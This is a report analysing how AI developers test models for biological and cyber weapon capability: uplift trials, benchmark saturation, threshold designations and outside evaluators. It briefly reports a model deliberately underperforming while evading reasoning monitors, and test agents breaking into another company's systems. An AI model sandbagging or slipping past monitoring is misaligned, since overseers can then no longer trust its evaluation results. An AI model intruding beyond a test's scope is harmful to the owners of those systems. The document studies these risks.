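Among the experts Parry and colleagues surveyed, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and nearly half of those who answered again didn't change their estimate. They said their estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Even a fivefold difference in success rates would only about double their original estimate, partly because an outbreak depends on much besides laboratory skill.

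They expected a repeat in 2026 to find a success rate of only 7% with AI. Anthropic was much more concerned about that year's models, and by June it believed Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help.

### Whether the first designation was justified

Epoch AI reviewed eight developers' biological tests in June 2025, three weeks after Anthropic designated Opus 4 and before Active Site's trial began. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Most of the public question sets were saturated. Epoch AI considered the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative because it asks about practical problems whose answers aren't on the internet.

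The developers described their other tests so briefly that outsiders mostly had to trust them. Some of the secrecy protects dangerous information, but Epoch AI noted that developers also left out harmless details, such as the range of possible scores. It added that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, since a worrying result brings extra work. Four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) appeared to have published nothing about biological tests.

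Sceptics about the danger raise two objections that the tests didn't resolve. They say that laboratory work takes physical skill that people learn only by doing it, and that a weapon-maker needs equipment that is expensive and hard to buy unnoticed. Epoch AI thought both objections had some merit but neither ruled out the danger. Virologists don't seem to regard physical skill as the main obstacle, and plenty of people already have access to a laboratory.

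It concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that models could help amateurs make biological weapons, mostly because the tests couldn't reveal much either way. It therefore judged that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating the ASL-3 protections. Active Site's result has since strengthened the sceptics' first objection, and the protections on Opus 4 now look more cautious than they may have needed to be. That doesn't make the decision wrong, because in May 2025 nobody had measured how novices would do in a laboratory, and the experts who guessed expected AI to help them much more than it did.

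### Cybersecurity, where the test can be the real thing

For cyberattacks, OpenAI was able to confirm that a model had reached the Critical threshold in its framework. A model meets this threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI first said that its new model, Astra, might reach this level. After more testing, it reported in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that Astra did.

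The existing tests had saturated here too. Astra scored 100% on a set of tasks that required exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on them, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protections to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

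The test directly measured the ability that the threshold describes, which is finding and exploiting real flaws in real software, so nobody had to estimate what the results would mean outside the test. OpenAI could run the software on its own machines and see within hours or days whether an attack worked. The equivalent in biology would be to make a weapon, so researchers use harmless substitutes and argue about how much the substitutes show.

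In response to the finding, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced abilities. The model came out as GPT-6 Astra two days after the announcement. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at the release, it was the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

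The contrast with biology has limits. Cyber tests aren't always safe. In July, agents taking one of OpenAI's tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The Critical threshold also concerns what a model can do alone. Measuring how much a model helps people takes participants and months of work in cybersecurity too. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial for the UK's AI Security Institute that ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and had 157 participants, about as many as Active Site had.

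It is also easier to trust a test result showing that a model has a dangerous ability than one showing that it doesn't, because a model can't fake a working attack but could hide an ability by deliberately doing badly. When OpenAI pushed Astra to underperform in tests, the model could avoid detection by the systems that monitor its reasoning. In 2025, the AI Security Institute had found that models could sometimes underperform on request, but had seen none do so spontaneously. If models became likely to underperform spontaneously, a low score in biology would no longer be enough to clear a model.

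### Too hard, or too few and too late

One explanation for the lack of a decisive biological test is that the question is too hard. A trial's result depends on the users' skill and the tasks the researchers chose, as well as on the model. Epoch AI warned that a laboratory trial could exaggerate a model's help if the tasks were too simple or the equipment was free. It also warned that a trial could understate that help if it was much shorter than a real project or its participants were less determined than a real attacker. Active Site consulted experts and ran pilot tests but still misjudged how difficult its tasks were. Trials of whether AI helps expert teams with novel weapons will be even harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success.

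The other explanation is that hardly anyone tried until 2025. In July of that year, the Future of Life Institute credited only one of seven developers with any uplift trial, and the largest laboratory trial any of them had described had eight participants. A researcher who co-authored Active Site's trial wrote in a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026) that it should have happened earlier. The researcher gave its cost as $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. A trial can therefore cost less than a question set that models will beat within months. The main obstacle was finding people who could run a trial. Active Site's took a team of four more than a year.

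The evidence supports the second explanation for the trials' imprecision. Anthropic's groups were too small and its upper limit may have been impossible to reach, and both faults would have taken little to fix. Active Site chose the wrong sample size because nobody had measured how many novices would succeed. A decent trial in 2024 would have measured that.

More money and an earlier start would have done less to shorten the delay, because even a trial with twice the staff has to wait for cells to grow and for beginners to learn. A laboratory trial like the current ones is therefore unlikely to clear a particular model in time. If trials had no other use, it would matter little that developers have a weak motive to run them. Trials are more useful for finding out which quick tests predict laboratory success, but that benefit is shared, so no single developer has much reason to pay for it.

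Default designation didn't stop Active Site's trial. The first session took place five weeks after Anthropic designated Opus 4, and the team is very unlikely to have designed the study, obtained ethical approval and recruited 153 people in that time.

### Faster and reusable designs

A better choice of tasks would make a trial much more informative for the same money. The number of people needed to detect a doubling of the success rate depends on how many succeed without AI. By a standard calculation, with an 80% chance of detecting the effect:

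| Success with only the internet | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 13.2% | about 250 |
| 15% | 30% | about 93 |
| 30% | 60% | about 31 |

Active Site's trial had about 76 participants in each group. With somewhat easier tasks, or more time, a smaller trial could have detected a doubling of the success rate. But if the tasks are too easy, there is too little room for improvement, as with a saturated test. More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so no model could have doubled that rate.

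The post for METR proposes running trials about twice a year, independently of model releases, to check whether developers' quick tests can be trusted. Epoch AI had also suggested a trial about every six months. If evidence were needed constantly, researchers could run one continuous trial, recruiting throughout and adding each new model as it came out. They could compare several models with the same internet group, so with tasks at which 30% succeed unaided, each extra model would take about 31 more people instead of 62. They would still have to keep adding some people to the internet group in case the internet or the recruits changed.

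Trials could also lead to better quick tests. Active Site's logs show where models misled people, for example with wrong DNA sequences. A developer could check in an afternoon whether a new model still makes those mistakes. If it does, the old result probably still applies to that part of the work, and if it doesn't, the developer knows to include that part in the next trial.

None of this works unless the developer can still restrict the model after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if a trial turns out badly, and the post accepts a few months of higher risk until then if misuse is unlikely. A developer that has published a model's weights can't take them back. The post calls for many more trials but, like Anthropic, favours building safeguards before any trial shows that they are needed.

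A continuous trial could also change the developer's calculation. Most of the $1.9 million went on fixed costs, and adding a model once the participants are in place is fairly simple. Suppose a developer could enter its model in a running trial for $0.5 million. In the earlier example where 60% of the cost of safeguards would continue anyway, the result was worth $1.5 million to the developer, too little to justify a $3 million trial of its own. But $1.5 million would more than cover a place in a shared trial, provided someone else had already set up the laboratory and the result arrived while the model was still in use.

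## What developers have tested since designating their models

A shared trial would be useful only if developers entered their models in it. The tests they have run since the first default designations give some idea of whether they would. The three views of default designation also lead to different predictions about those tests.

| View | Tests at the designated threshold | Tests at the next threshold | Tests of safeguards |
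|---|---|---|---|
| Designation weakens the motive to test | fewer | more, while a result could still change something | no clear prediction |
| Designation frees effort for safeguards | fewer | no clear prediction | more |
| A costly default encourages testing | more, if the safeguards are a burden | more, to avoid a costlier default | no clear prediction |

The first two views both imply that testing at the designated threshold will fall, but they differ on whether that matters. Only the third implies that it will grow. A fall would therefore be evidence against the third view, but it wouldn't prove that designation was the cause, because testing could also fall as tests saturate and models become more dangerous.

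Anthropic has the most useful public record because it publishes a system card with each major model and its thresholds have stayed similar enough to compare. CB-1 closely resembles CBRN-3, the threshold Anthropic based its designation of Claude Opus 4 on. CB-2 roughly matches CBRN-4, the next threshold up under the old policy, although Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons again before its August 2026 risk report.

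### Old tests for known weapons

When Anthropic designated Opus 4 in May 2025, its evidence included a written planning trial, probing by outside experts, two long virology tasks, the Virology Capabilities Test, and 33 questions on biological weapons. By June 2026, when it released Claude Mythos 5 (Fable 5 with looser safeguards for vetted users), its evidence no longer included the planning trial or the 33 questions. Only three tests specifically targeted CB-1. All three were automated, and Anthropic described them as previously developed. It reused them in September for Mythos 5.1.

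| Test | Threshold | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | CB-1 | reused | reused |
| Virology Capabilities Test | CB-1 | reused | reused, with a technical update |
| Evading DNA screening | CB-1 | reused | reused, due to be retired |
| RNA prediction and design | CB-2 | reused, with new measures | reused |
| Virus-shell prediction | CB-2 | reused | reused |
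| Uplift trial in biology | CB-2 | five teams of three | none described |
| Uplift trial in chemistry | CB-2 | ten chemists | none described |
| Expert red-teaming | both | yes | yes |
| Tabletop exercise | both | six biologists | five biologists |
| Red-teaming by Anthropic's own science fellows | both | no | new |

Neither card has a new test aimed only at CB-1. The number aimed only at CB-2, the next threshold, fell from four to two between June and September.

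These counts are rough, partly because a test can move from one part of a system card to another. In February 2026 Anthropic listed a computational biology test called BioMysteryBench among Opus 4.6's tests for dangerous capabilities. In September it listed the same test among those for Mythos 5.1's useful life-science abilities.

Developers can no longer learn much from the old CB-1 tests. Anthropic updated the Virology Capabilities Test between June and September so that newer models could use their settings for longer reasoning. Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56% on the old version, but the order reversed on the new one, with Mythos 5 at 59% and Opus 5 at 55%. Anthropic didn't regard these differences as meaningful. Both models scored far above the human specialists' 22% on both versions.

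In 2025 Anthropic treated a score above 80% on the long virology tasks as ruling a model in. Mythos 5 scored 77% on one task and 91% on the other, and Mythos 5.1 scored 81% and 87%. Mythos 5.1 has therefore passed the 2025 threshold on both tasks, if its scores are comparable with those from 2025, when Anthropic counted five attempts at each task. Anthropic has since relabelled 80% as a mark of "notable" capability, and it concluded only that Mythos 5.1 may be above CB-1.

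The scores also depend on how a model writes. Mythos 5 scored slightly lower than two earlier models on the first task, which Anthropic attributed to shorter answers that left out small steps the graders gave points for, rather than to reduced capability.

The DNA test measures whether a model can design fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5 met the criteria for two of ten viruses and Mythos 5.1 for one. Anthropic plans to drop the test because the automatic grading can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that wouldn't. It also changed the threshold for high concern between the two cards. In June a model reached the threshold if its designs evaded every screening method for a single virus, but in September they had to meet all five criteria for all ten viruses on every method. Dropping a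 poor proxy is sensible, but Anthropic named no replacement, which would leave CB-1 with two kinds of automated test, both from before the first designation.

The main exception to this decline is the large laboratory trial with novices in mid-2025, which the organisers almost certainly planned before Anthropic designated Opus 4. Neither the June nor the September card lists a successor to that trial.

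### More work on novel weapons

CB-2 concerns whether a model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic's automated tests for it come from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, which uses unpublished data so that models can't have seen the answers in training.

In one of them, a participant receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an undisclosed experiment. The participant has to work out what makes a sequence score highly, predict the scores of other sequences, and design new ones to score as high as possible. Dyno has given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field since 2018. Anthropic uses their results as a baseline, so these people were not part of a new trial for either card. In September, Mythos 5.1 made better predictions than at least 90% of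 them.

The RNA task had also become worse at separating Anthropic's best models. In June, the company added two measures that separated them better: how well a model predicts the scores of the top 5% of sequences, and how good its typical design is, rather than its best. Anthropic made no similar change to the Virology Capabilities Test, which it had declared saturated more than a year earlier. One would expect this difference if Anthropic still needed an answer about CB-2 but not about CB-1.

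The company also ran a longer version of the RNA task, in which models had 24 hours instead of two, twice as much text to work with, and reports from eight earlier attempts. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in this version, so the short one may understate what a determined user could get from the model.

In the virus-shell test, models predict which altered shells will assemble properly. Anthropic's threshold for notable ability was beating a specialised protein model, but by June every model from Sonnet 4.6 onwards had done so. One version of the test still distinguished between models for a while. When Anthropic supplied data from a different type of virus, older models did worse than with no data, while Mythos 5 did not. By September, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 could handle the misleading data too.

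Anthropic had used both Dyno tests on models before Mythos 5, and it doesn't seem to have added any other automated CB-2 test between late May and September. It relied more on exercises with people.

In June, the strongest sign that Mythos 5 might be close to CB-2 came from a tabletop exercise, in which people plan a project on paper. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams with one, which suggested that the model had made up for their lack of expertise.

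Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with five biologists, and this time the specialists' teams did slightly better on average. The graders still couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. With so few teams, results can change by chance. If the two kinds of team had been equally good in June, the teams without specialists would still have taken the top two places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5).

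The expert red-teaming was also small, with three chemistry experts rating Mythos 5.1. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it the lowest score, zero. Anthropic based its finding that the model was below CB-2 largely on such judgements, and said it held this view with some uncertainty.

By November the exercises were larger. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from two new scenarios with 16 participants each, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare-earth metals. In the first, 13 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without Mythos 5.2, and 14 said so in the second. But no plan so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again decided that the model was below CB-2. Mowshowitz, who writes a blog on AI, agreed but wanted to know what result would have changed the decision.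 Without an answer, even a much larger exercise might not settle which side of the threshold a model is on.

By contrast, the number of uplift trials described in Anthropic's cards fell from two in February to none in September. The February card for Opus 4.6 lists two in biology, one of them explicitly for the next level of safeguards. The April card for Mythos Preview also has two, and the June card has one in biology and one in chemistry. The September card mentions uplift trials among the company's methods and evidence but doesn't describe any. One of these mentions repeats a sentence from the June card almost word for word, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic ran a new trial.

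CB-2 may follow the same course as CB-1. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 close to the CB-2 threshold but below it, and still blocked a much wider range of biology questions for Fable 5. It kept the wider blocking after deciding that Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2. Finding that a model is below CB-2 therefore doesn't remove the most burdensome safeguards, while finding that it is above could still lead Anthropic to add more. This is hard to reconcile with the view that developers will test their models to escape those safeguards.

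### How a designation passes to the next model

Anthropic no longer needs much new evidence to treat a model as having reached CB-1. In September it reasoned that Mythos 5.1 was generally more capable than earlier models it had "conservatively treated" as having reached CB-1. When it assessed Mythos 5 in June, it gave more weight to its tests, especially the red-teaming and the tabletop exercise. But it also pointed to the model's strength compared with models for which it hadn't ruled out CB-1, and wrote that all this would make Anthropic "classify it as CB-1 by default without compelling evidence to the contrary".

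Each designation rests partly on the one before, and the series goes back to Opus 4, which Anthropic never concluded was above the threshold. If Opus 4 had a 60% chance of being above it, a more capable successor should have at least the same chance. But the comparison alone can't show whether the successor's chance is 61% or 99%, and it doesn't require another test.

In the September card, Anthropic also states an exception to its usual testing. For some models that "do not push the frontier", it may leave out demanding investigations such as uplift trials, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment of the risk. The June card for Mythos 5 describes the usual kinds of evidence without this exception, but a few weeks later Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 for biological risk with automated tests alone, which is consistent with it.

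This is close to the reasoning behind the first view. But the exception depends on how capable a model is compared with others, and it doesn't mention default designation, so Anthropic could apply it to a weak model that had never been designated. The exception is also justified in many cases, because if a more capable model has already turned out to be below CB-2, there is little point in an expensive trial to show that a weaker one is too.

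The same argument doesn't work for CB-1, because Anthropic's most capable models have crossed that threshold or might have, and a weaker model could be on either side of it. Smaller models are also the most likely to be below CB-1, so the exception saves money on the trials most likely to lift a designation.

Mythos 5.1 doesn't obviously qualify for the exception. Anthropic called it its most capable model and wrote that it advanced the frontier in several fields. In biology, however, Anthropic found only modest gains over Mythos 5, and may have thought that another pair of uplift trials three months after the last would add little.

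In the September card, Anthropic also writes that it "may spend less time discussing" whether a model has passed a threshold once the protections needed for a model past that threshold are in place. It could write less about this while testing just as much. The corresponding passage in June was about going into less detail on the analysis. Neither passage commits Anthropic to running fewer tests, so they are weaker evidence of a decline in testing than the missing trials are.

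### Tests of safeguards

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic built harder safeguard tests of how the model handles harmful and harmless requests, because the older ones were close to saturation. The new tests include ambiguous requests and conversations with several turns. Most aren't about weapons, but they show that the company replaces saturated tests when it has a use for the results.

Anthropic has also kept paying outsiders to attack its classifiers, most recently through the public bounty on Fable 5. The September card's cybersecurity section reports how well the safeguards cover harmful requests and withstand attack. Its section on chemical and biological weapons lists the protections and refers readers to the August risk report for the reasons to trust them.

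This is consistent with the view that default designation frees effort for safeguards, but also with the company simply having grown. Anthropic needs to know whether a classifier works before each launch, whatever it believes about the underlying model. Commercial pressure also favours testing classifiers, because customers are happier as soon as a classifier blocks fewer harmless questions. A trial showing that novices gain little from a model would please them only if Anthropic then removed the safeguards.

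### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In biology, OpenAI has clearly tested a model at the designated threshold once, in August 2025, when gpt-oss had to pass a test before OpenAI could publish its weights. The GPT-5 system card, published the same month, included a new set of questions on troubleshooting laboratory procedures alongside SecureBio's existing tests. OpenAI probably began work on those questions before it designated ChatGPT agent as High, since it released GPT-5 only three weeks after ChatGPT agent.

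OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold and designated it as a precaution. By September, OpenAI was testing whether Astra had reached the next level, Critical, and it no longer mattered much whether GPT-5.3-Codex had really been High.

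This looks like Anthropic's move from CB-1 to CB-2, but the same motive might not have led to an equally clear test in biology. Anthropic said in June that it couldn't confirm in a laboratory whether Mythos 5's biological designs would work.

Google DeepMind's early warnings should in principle lead to more testing, because they leave time to investigate before a model reaches a threshold. But the mitigations the company added when Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered a warning also make that testing much less urgent. Without a deadline for the further study that Google DeepMind said it needed, the company can release a newer model with the same protections and start over on the same question.

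### Explanations other than designation

Anthropic dropped many tests because its models had saturated them. The clearest evidence comes from a threshold that its models haven't reached, for AI that could replace its researchers or greatly accelerate their work. Anthropic ran two sets of automated tests on AI research for Opus 4.6. It dropped them all for Mythos 5.1 because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them. Default designation can't be the reason, since the company had decided that the threshold didn't apply.

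The developer still tried to answer the question, relying on its researchers' daily experience with the model, measures of how fast their work was progressing, and outside testing by METR. At CB-1, by contrast, it kept the saturated tests and added nothing specific to that threshold. Saturation can therefore explain why an old test stops being useful, but not why the developer doesn't look for a better one.

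A better test for CB-1 may be harder to find, since the most informative one is a long laboratory trial. But easier additions were possible, such as a quick test built from the mistakes that misled novices in the 2025 laboratory trial. Neither the June nor the September card lists such a test.

Short release cycles better explain the lack of laboratory trials. Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September and, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its successor followed 69 days later, on 9 November. A trial with eight weeks of laboratory work would have left 13 days for all the other work, including recruiting and analysis. Anthropic was already aware of the time pressure in February, when the Opus 4.6 card included a section on keeping evaluations sound when time is short.

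But a written trial takes much less time, and the 2025 planning trial gave people at most two days. For Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran a chemistry trial with ten people (seven with the model and three with only the internet) and a biology trial with another 15. It had time for both, so it probably had time for a planning trial with novices, but it chose to spend that time on CB-2.

Anthropic might also have run tests that it didn't publish, so the published tests are a minimum. Details of how a model helps with weapons can be dangerous, and the company redacts parts of its risk reports. Confidentiality is a less convincing reason for not mentioning a trial at all, though, because the June card described two without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

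The most serious alternative is that the models really are above CB-1. In June, Anthropic's assessments suggested that Mythos 5 could give specific, practical information that saved even experts a lot of time. In the chemistry trial, people with the model did significantly better than those with only the internet. These findings and the virology scores make it likely that the strongest models of 2026 can help people with basic training, though nobody has measured how much that help would achieve in a laboratory.

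If Anthropic is nearly sure of this, another test at CB-1 would be poor value under any policy. In the earlier example, the safeguards cost $50 million. If there were only a 5% chance that the model was below the threshold, with the whole cost of the safeguards at stake and the other values unchanged, the test would be worth $625,000 to the developer but would cost $3 million. A rule that required a positive finding before safeguards would lead to the same decision once the developer had made that finding.

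State weapons programmes are also a good reason to care more about CB-2. Anthropic explained its wider blocking of biology questions by citing a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such states already have trained staff and laboratories, so help for novices would make little difference to them, but help that replaced a scarce specialist might. A company worried about these states would move its biologists to CB-2 even if CB-1 had never come with a default.

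For the Mythos models, these two explanations seem to explain most of the lack of new CB-1 tests. They are less convincing for Opus 4 in 2025, when Anthropic didn't know whether the model had crossed the threshold, and for Sonnet 5, which is less capable than the Mythos models. Default designation probably matters most in cases like these, where a test might have shown that the model was below the threshold but the developer had little to gain from finding out.

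### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The number of published tests is a poor measure of how much effort developers put into testing. Writing a set of automated questions can take hundreds of hours and rerunning it almost none, but each counts as one test. Developers could clear up much of the uncertainty by publishing how much they spend on testing and how many people work on it for each threshold, starting about a year before their first designation.

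| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Designation weakened the motive | Spending on tests at the designated threshold fell soon after the designation, even for models that might have been below it |
| Effort moved to safeguards | The same staff or budget moved from those tests to classifiers or security |
| Saturation | Spending on old tests fell at every threshold, and developers tried to replace them where an answer was still needed |
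| Short release cycles | Spending moved from long trials to short ones at every threshold |
| Confidentiality | Spending and staff held steady while the number of published tests fell |
| Models were above the threshold | Spending fell once strong evidence of danger arrived, and fell later for smaller models |

No single row would be conclusive, because several explanations can be true at once, but comparing thresholds would help. For example, a company might cut its annual spending on tests for known weapons from $4 million to $1 million after a designation, while cutting spending on tests of AI research, where it has made no designation, from $2 million to $1 million. If saturation and short release cycles affected both equally, spending on the weapons tests should have halved too, to $2 million. The other $1 million of the cut would need another explanation, such as the designation or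 growing confidence that the models were dangerous.

In some cases, staff time would be more informative than spending. AI companies have grown so fast that a company could spend more on biological tests every year while assigning them a shrinking share of its safety staff. A record of which biologists worked on what would also show whether designation frees people to work on safeguards. If the biologists who once ran trials with novices now write rules for classifiers, that would give the second view some direct support. If they now run tabletop exercises for CB-2, their effort has moved to another kind of testing.

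Spending records would still miss tests that nobody started. The best evidence about those would be a list of proposals that the developer turned down, with dates and reasons. If the list showed that the developer turned down a second novice trial in 2025 because the safeguards would stay on regardless, that would be strong evidence for the first view. If the reason was that the trial would take too long, or that staff already agreed the model was dangerous, that would suggest a different cause. Google DeepMind could add similar evidence by publishing what each early warning led to and how long the follow-up took.

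Anthropic cleared one of its smaller models, Haiku 4.5, in October 2025 but treated another, Sonnet 5, as above CB-1 in June 2026. Sonnet 5 was more capable, which would justify more testing if Anthropic still wanted to know whether it was below the threshold. If the records showed that Anthropic spent more on clearing Haiku 4.5 than on testing Sonnet 5, the most likely reason would be that only Haiku 4.5's result could change what the company did.

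## What outside evaluators can change

An outside evaluator may want a test result that confirms a model is dangerous, even if the developer has no use for it. By the earlier formula, a test saves the developer money only if it rules out the danger and lets the company drop its safeguards. The evaluator doesn't pay for those safeguards, so it can value both results equally.

In the earlier example, a test that cost $3 million was worth $1.5 million to the developer and $5 million to governments and researchers. A body acting for the governments and researchers would buy it, even if every safeguard were certain to stay and the test were therefore worth nothing to the developer.

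An outsider can also use a result that comes too late for the developer, as Active Site's did, because other companies keep releasing open-weight models almost as capable as the one tested. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) put these models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones on common benchmarks. Users can run open-weight models without classifiers, so a slow trial of a closed model may still give early warning about the open models that follow, if those are about equally good at biology.

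### One test for many developers

Outside evaluators can spread the cost of a test over several companies' models, because the companies are testing for nearly the same thing. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* compares the thresholds of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and finds that they are mostly slight variations on a single threshold for help to novices.

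Suppose a laboratory trial costs $2 million to set up plus $0.3 million per model, and the result is worth $1.5 million to each model's developer. A trial of one model would cost $2.3 million, more than the result is worth to its developer. A trial of four models would cost $3.2 million, or $0.8 million each, so all four developers would gain by taking part. Someone has to organise the trial and collect the money, and the developers may trust an outside body to do this more than they would trust one another.

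Developers already share question sets in this way. Epoch AI found that SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test was one of the three public question sets developers used most often in biological testing. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write in *SecureBio AI* that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in documents for major releases.

An outside evaluator can also hide questions from the companies it tests. According to SecureBio's published principles, it keeps one set of tasks to itself and checks whether models do worse on those than on the tasks it shares. A large gap would suggest a model had seen some of the shared tasks in training. SecureBio reports only summary scores, so developers can't train their models towards particular questions. These precautions protect a test from leaks, but the test will still saturate as models get better at biology.

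Outside evaluators also have their own motives. An organisation set up to reduce biological risk may find it easier to raise money when its results are alarming. One that sells licences to developers, as SecureBio does, needs tests they can rerun for every release, which favours question sets over eight-week laboratory studies. SecureBio has also given developers datasets and lists of dangerous topics for filtering training data, so it may assess models that it helped to make safer. It discloses its funding and other conflicts of interest, and refuses any payment that depends on the results.

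### Who pays for biological tests

Mueller and Donoughe, who run SecureBio and its AI team, say its funding sources include a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, several grants from the Frontier Model Forum, and licence fees from developers. SecureBio also has a research contract with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, and a part in a contract to supply biological tests to the EU's AI Office. Mueller and Donoughe don't say how much money comes from each source. The AI team tripled in size in 2025.

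The Forum is an association of developers, so its grants let rivals pool money for research that none of them would fund alone. The Forum and the nonprofit Sentinel Bio both helped pay for Active Site's trial. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute can use public money, and the British institute has done its own laboratory work.

Developers now plan to spend far more on outside evaluation than a trial costs. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years. If Anthropic spreads its share evenly, one year's spending would pay for more than 100 trials like Active Site's, which cost $1.9 million. A shortage of money therefore can't explain a lack of laboratory trials, at least from now on, but whoever controls the money may prefer to spend it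 on something else. The partnership will include attacks on models, tests of safeguards, and assessments of alignment, meaning whether models pursue the goals their developers intend, but the announcement doesn't single out biology.

Anthropic admits that a developer paying its own evaluator is a problem, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the company's view that pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator with one large client has a reason not to annoy it. If developers paid into a common fund and someone else chose the evaluators, no single developer could threaten to take its business elsewhere.

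### Access and consent

Outside evaluators also need time with the model. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological filters switched off. The model beat every expert's score on the question sets and did well on longer tasks, though the results on the longer tasks were less conclusive. A week is long enough for automated tests but too short for a laboratory trial. An evaluator that wants to run a trial needs months of continued access after release to a version without the usual classifiers.

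Developers can also simply refuse. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute for testing. Whatever the reason in that case, a right to refuse is worth most to a developer when it expects bad news. The tests that outsiders get to run may therefore be the ones least likely to embarrass anyone. (Legal duties could change this.)

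Outside evaluators can do some checks without access to the model if the developer describes its own tests well enough. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for such descriptions, covering what a chemical or biological test measures, how the developer ran it and how the result affected its decisions. SecureBio and METR staff were among the contributors. If a developer followed the standard, outsiders could more easily spot an upper limit that no model could reach, like the one in Anthropic's 2025 planning trial.

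### The agreements of autumn 2026

In October and November, two developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic began with six people from METR, a nonprofit. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

| Host | Evaluator | Subject of the first work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research |
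| OpenAI | Apollo Research | whether models try to subvert their alignment or the controls on them |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | what happens inside models during training |
| OpenAI | METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of one kind of training, and later its monitoring |
| OpenAI | Transluce | the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |

None of this covers biological capability. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* mentions safeguards, but these are for models in training and in internal use, not the classifiers that stop a customer from getting help with a virus.

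METR's access at Anthropic is the more generous. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as like an employee's, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says it includes company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions.

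In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could describe how the redactions affected its findings, so readers know roughly what they are missing, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust. A report on biology would probably have more evidence removed, because some of it could help attackers as well as competitors.

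OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive. Apollo's team has six people and four months, and Transluce has six weeks. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's explanation of its terms. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

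Extending these agreements to biology would require expertise in the field as well as new contract terms. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. METR is best known for testing how well models work on their own, and its six people at Anthropic would need virologists to judge a biological trial. SecureBio has that expertise and also works with Anthropic, but Anthropic gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish.

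### Reviewing a developer's biological findings

Before releasing Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic gave outsiders a near-final version to review for some dangers, such as the model acting on its own, but it disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological capability. Critics agreed with Anthropic that the model was probably below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but objected that nobody outside the company had checked a finding that depended so heavily on the judgement of a few experts.

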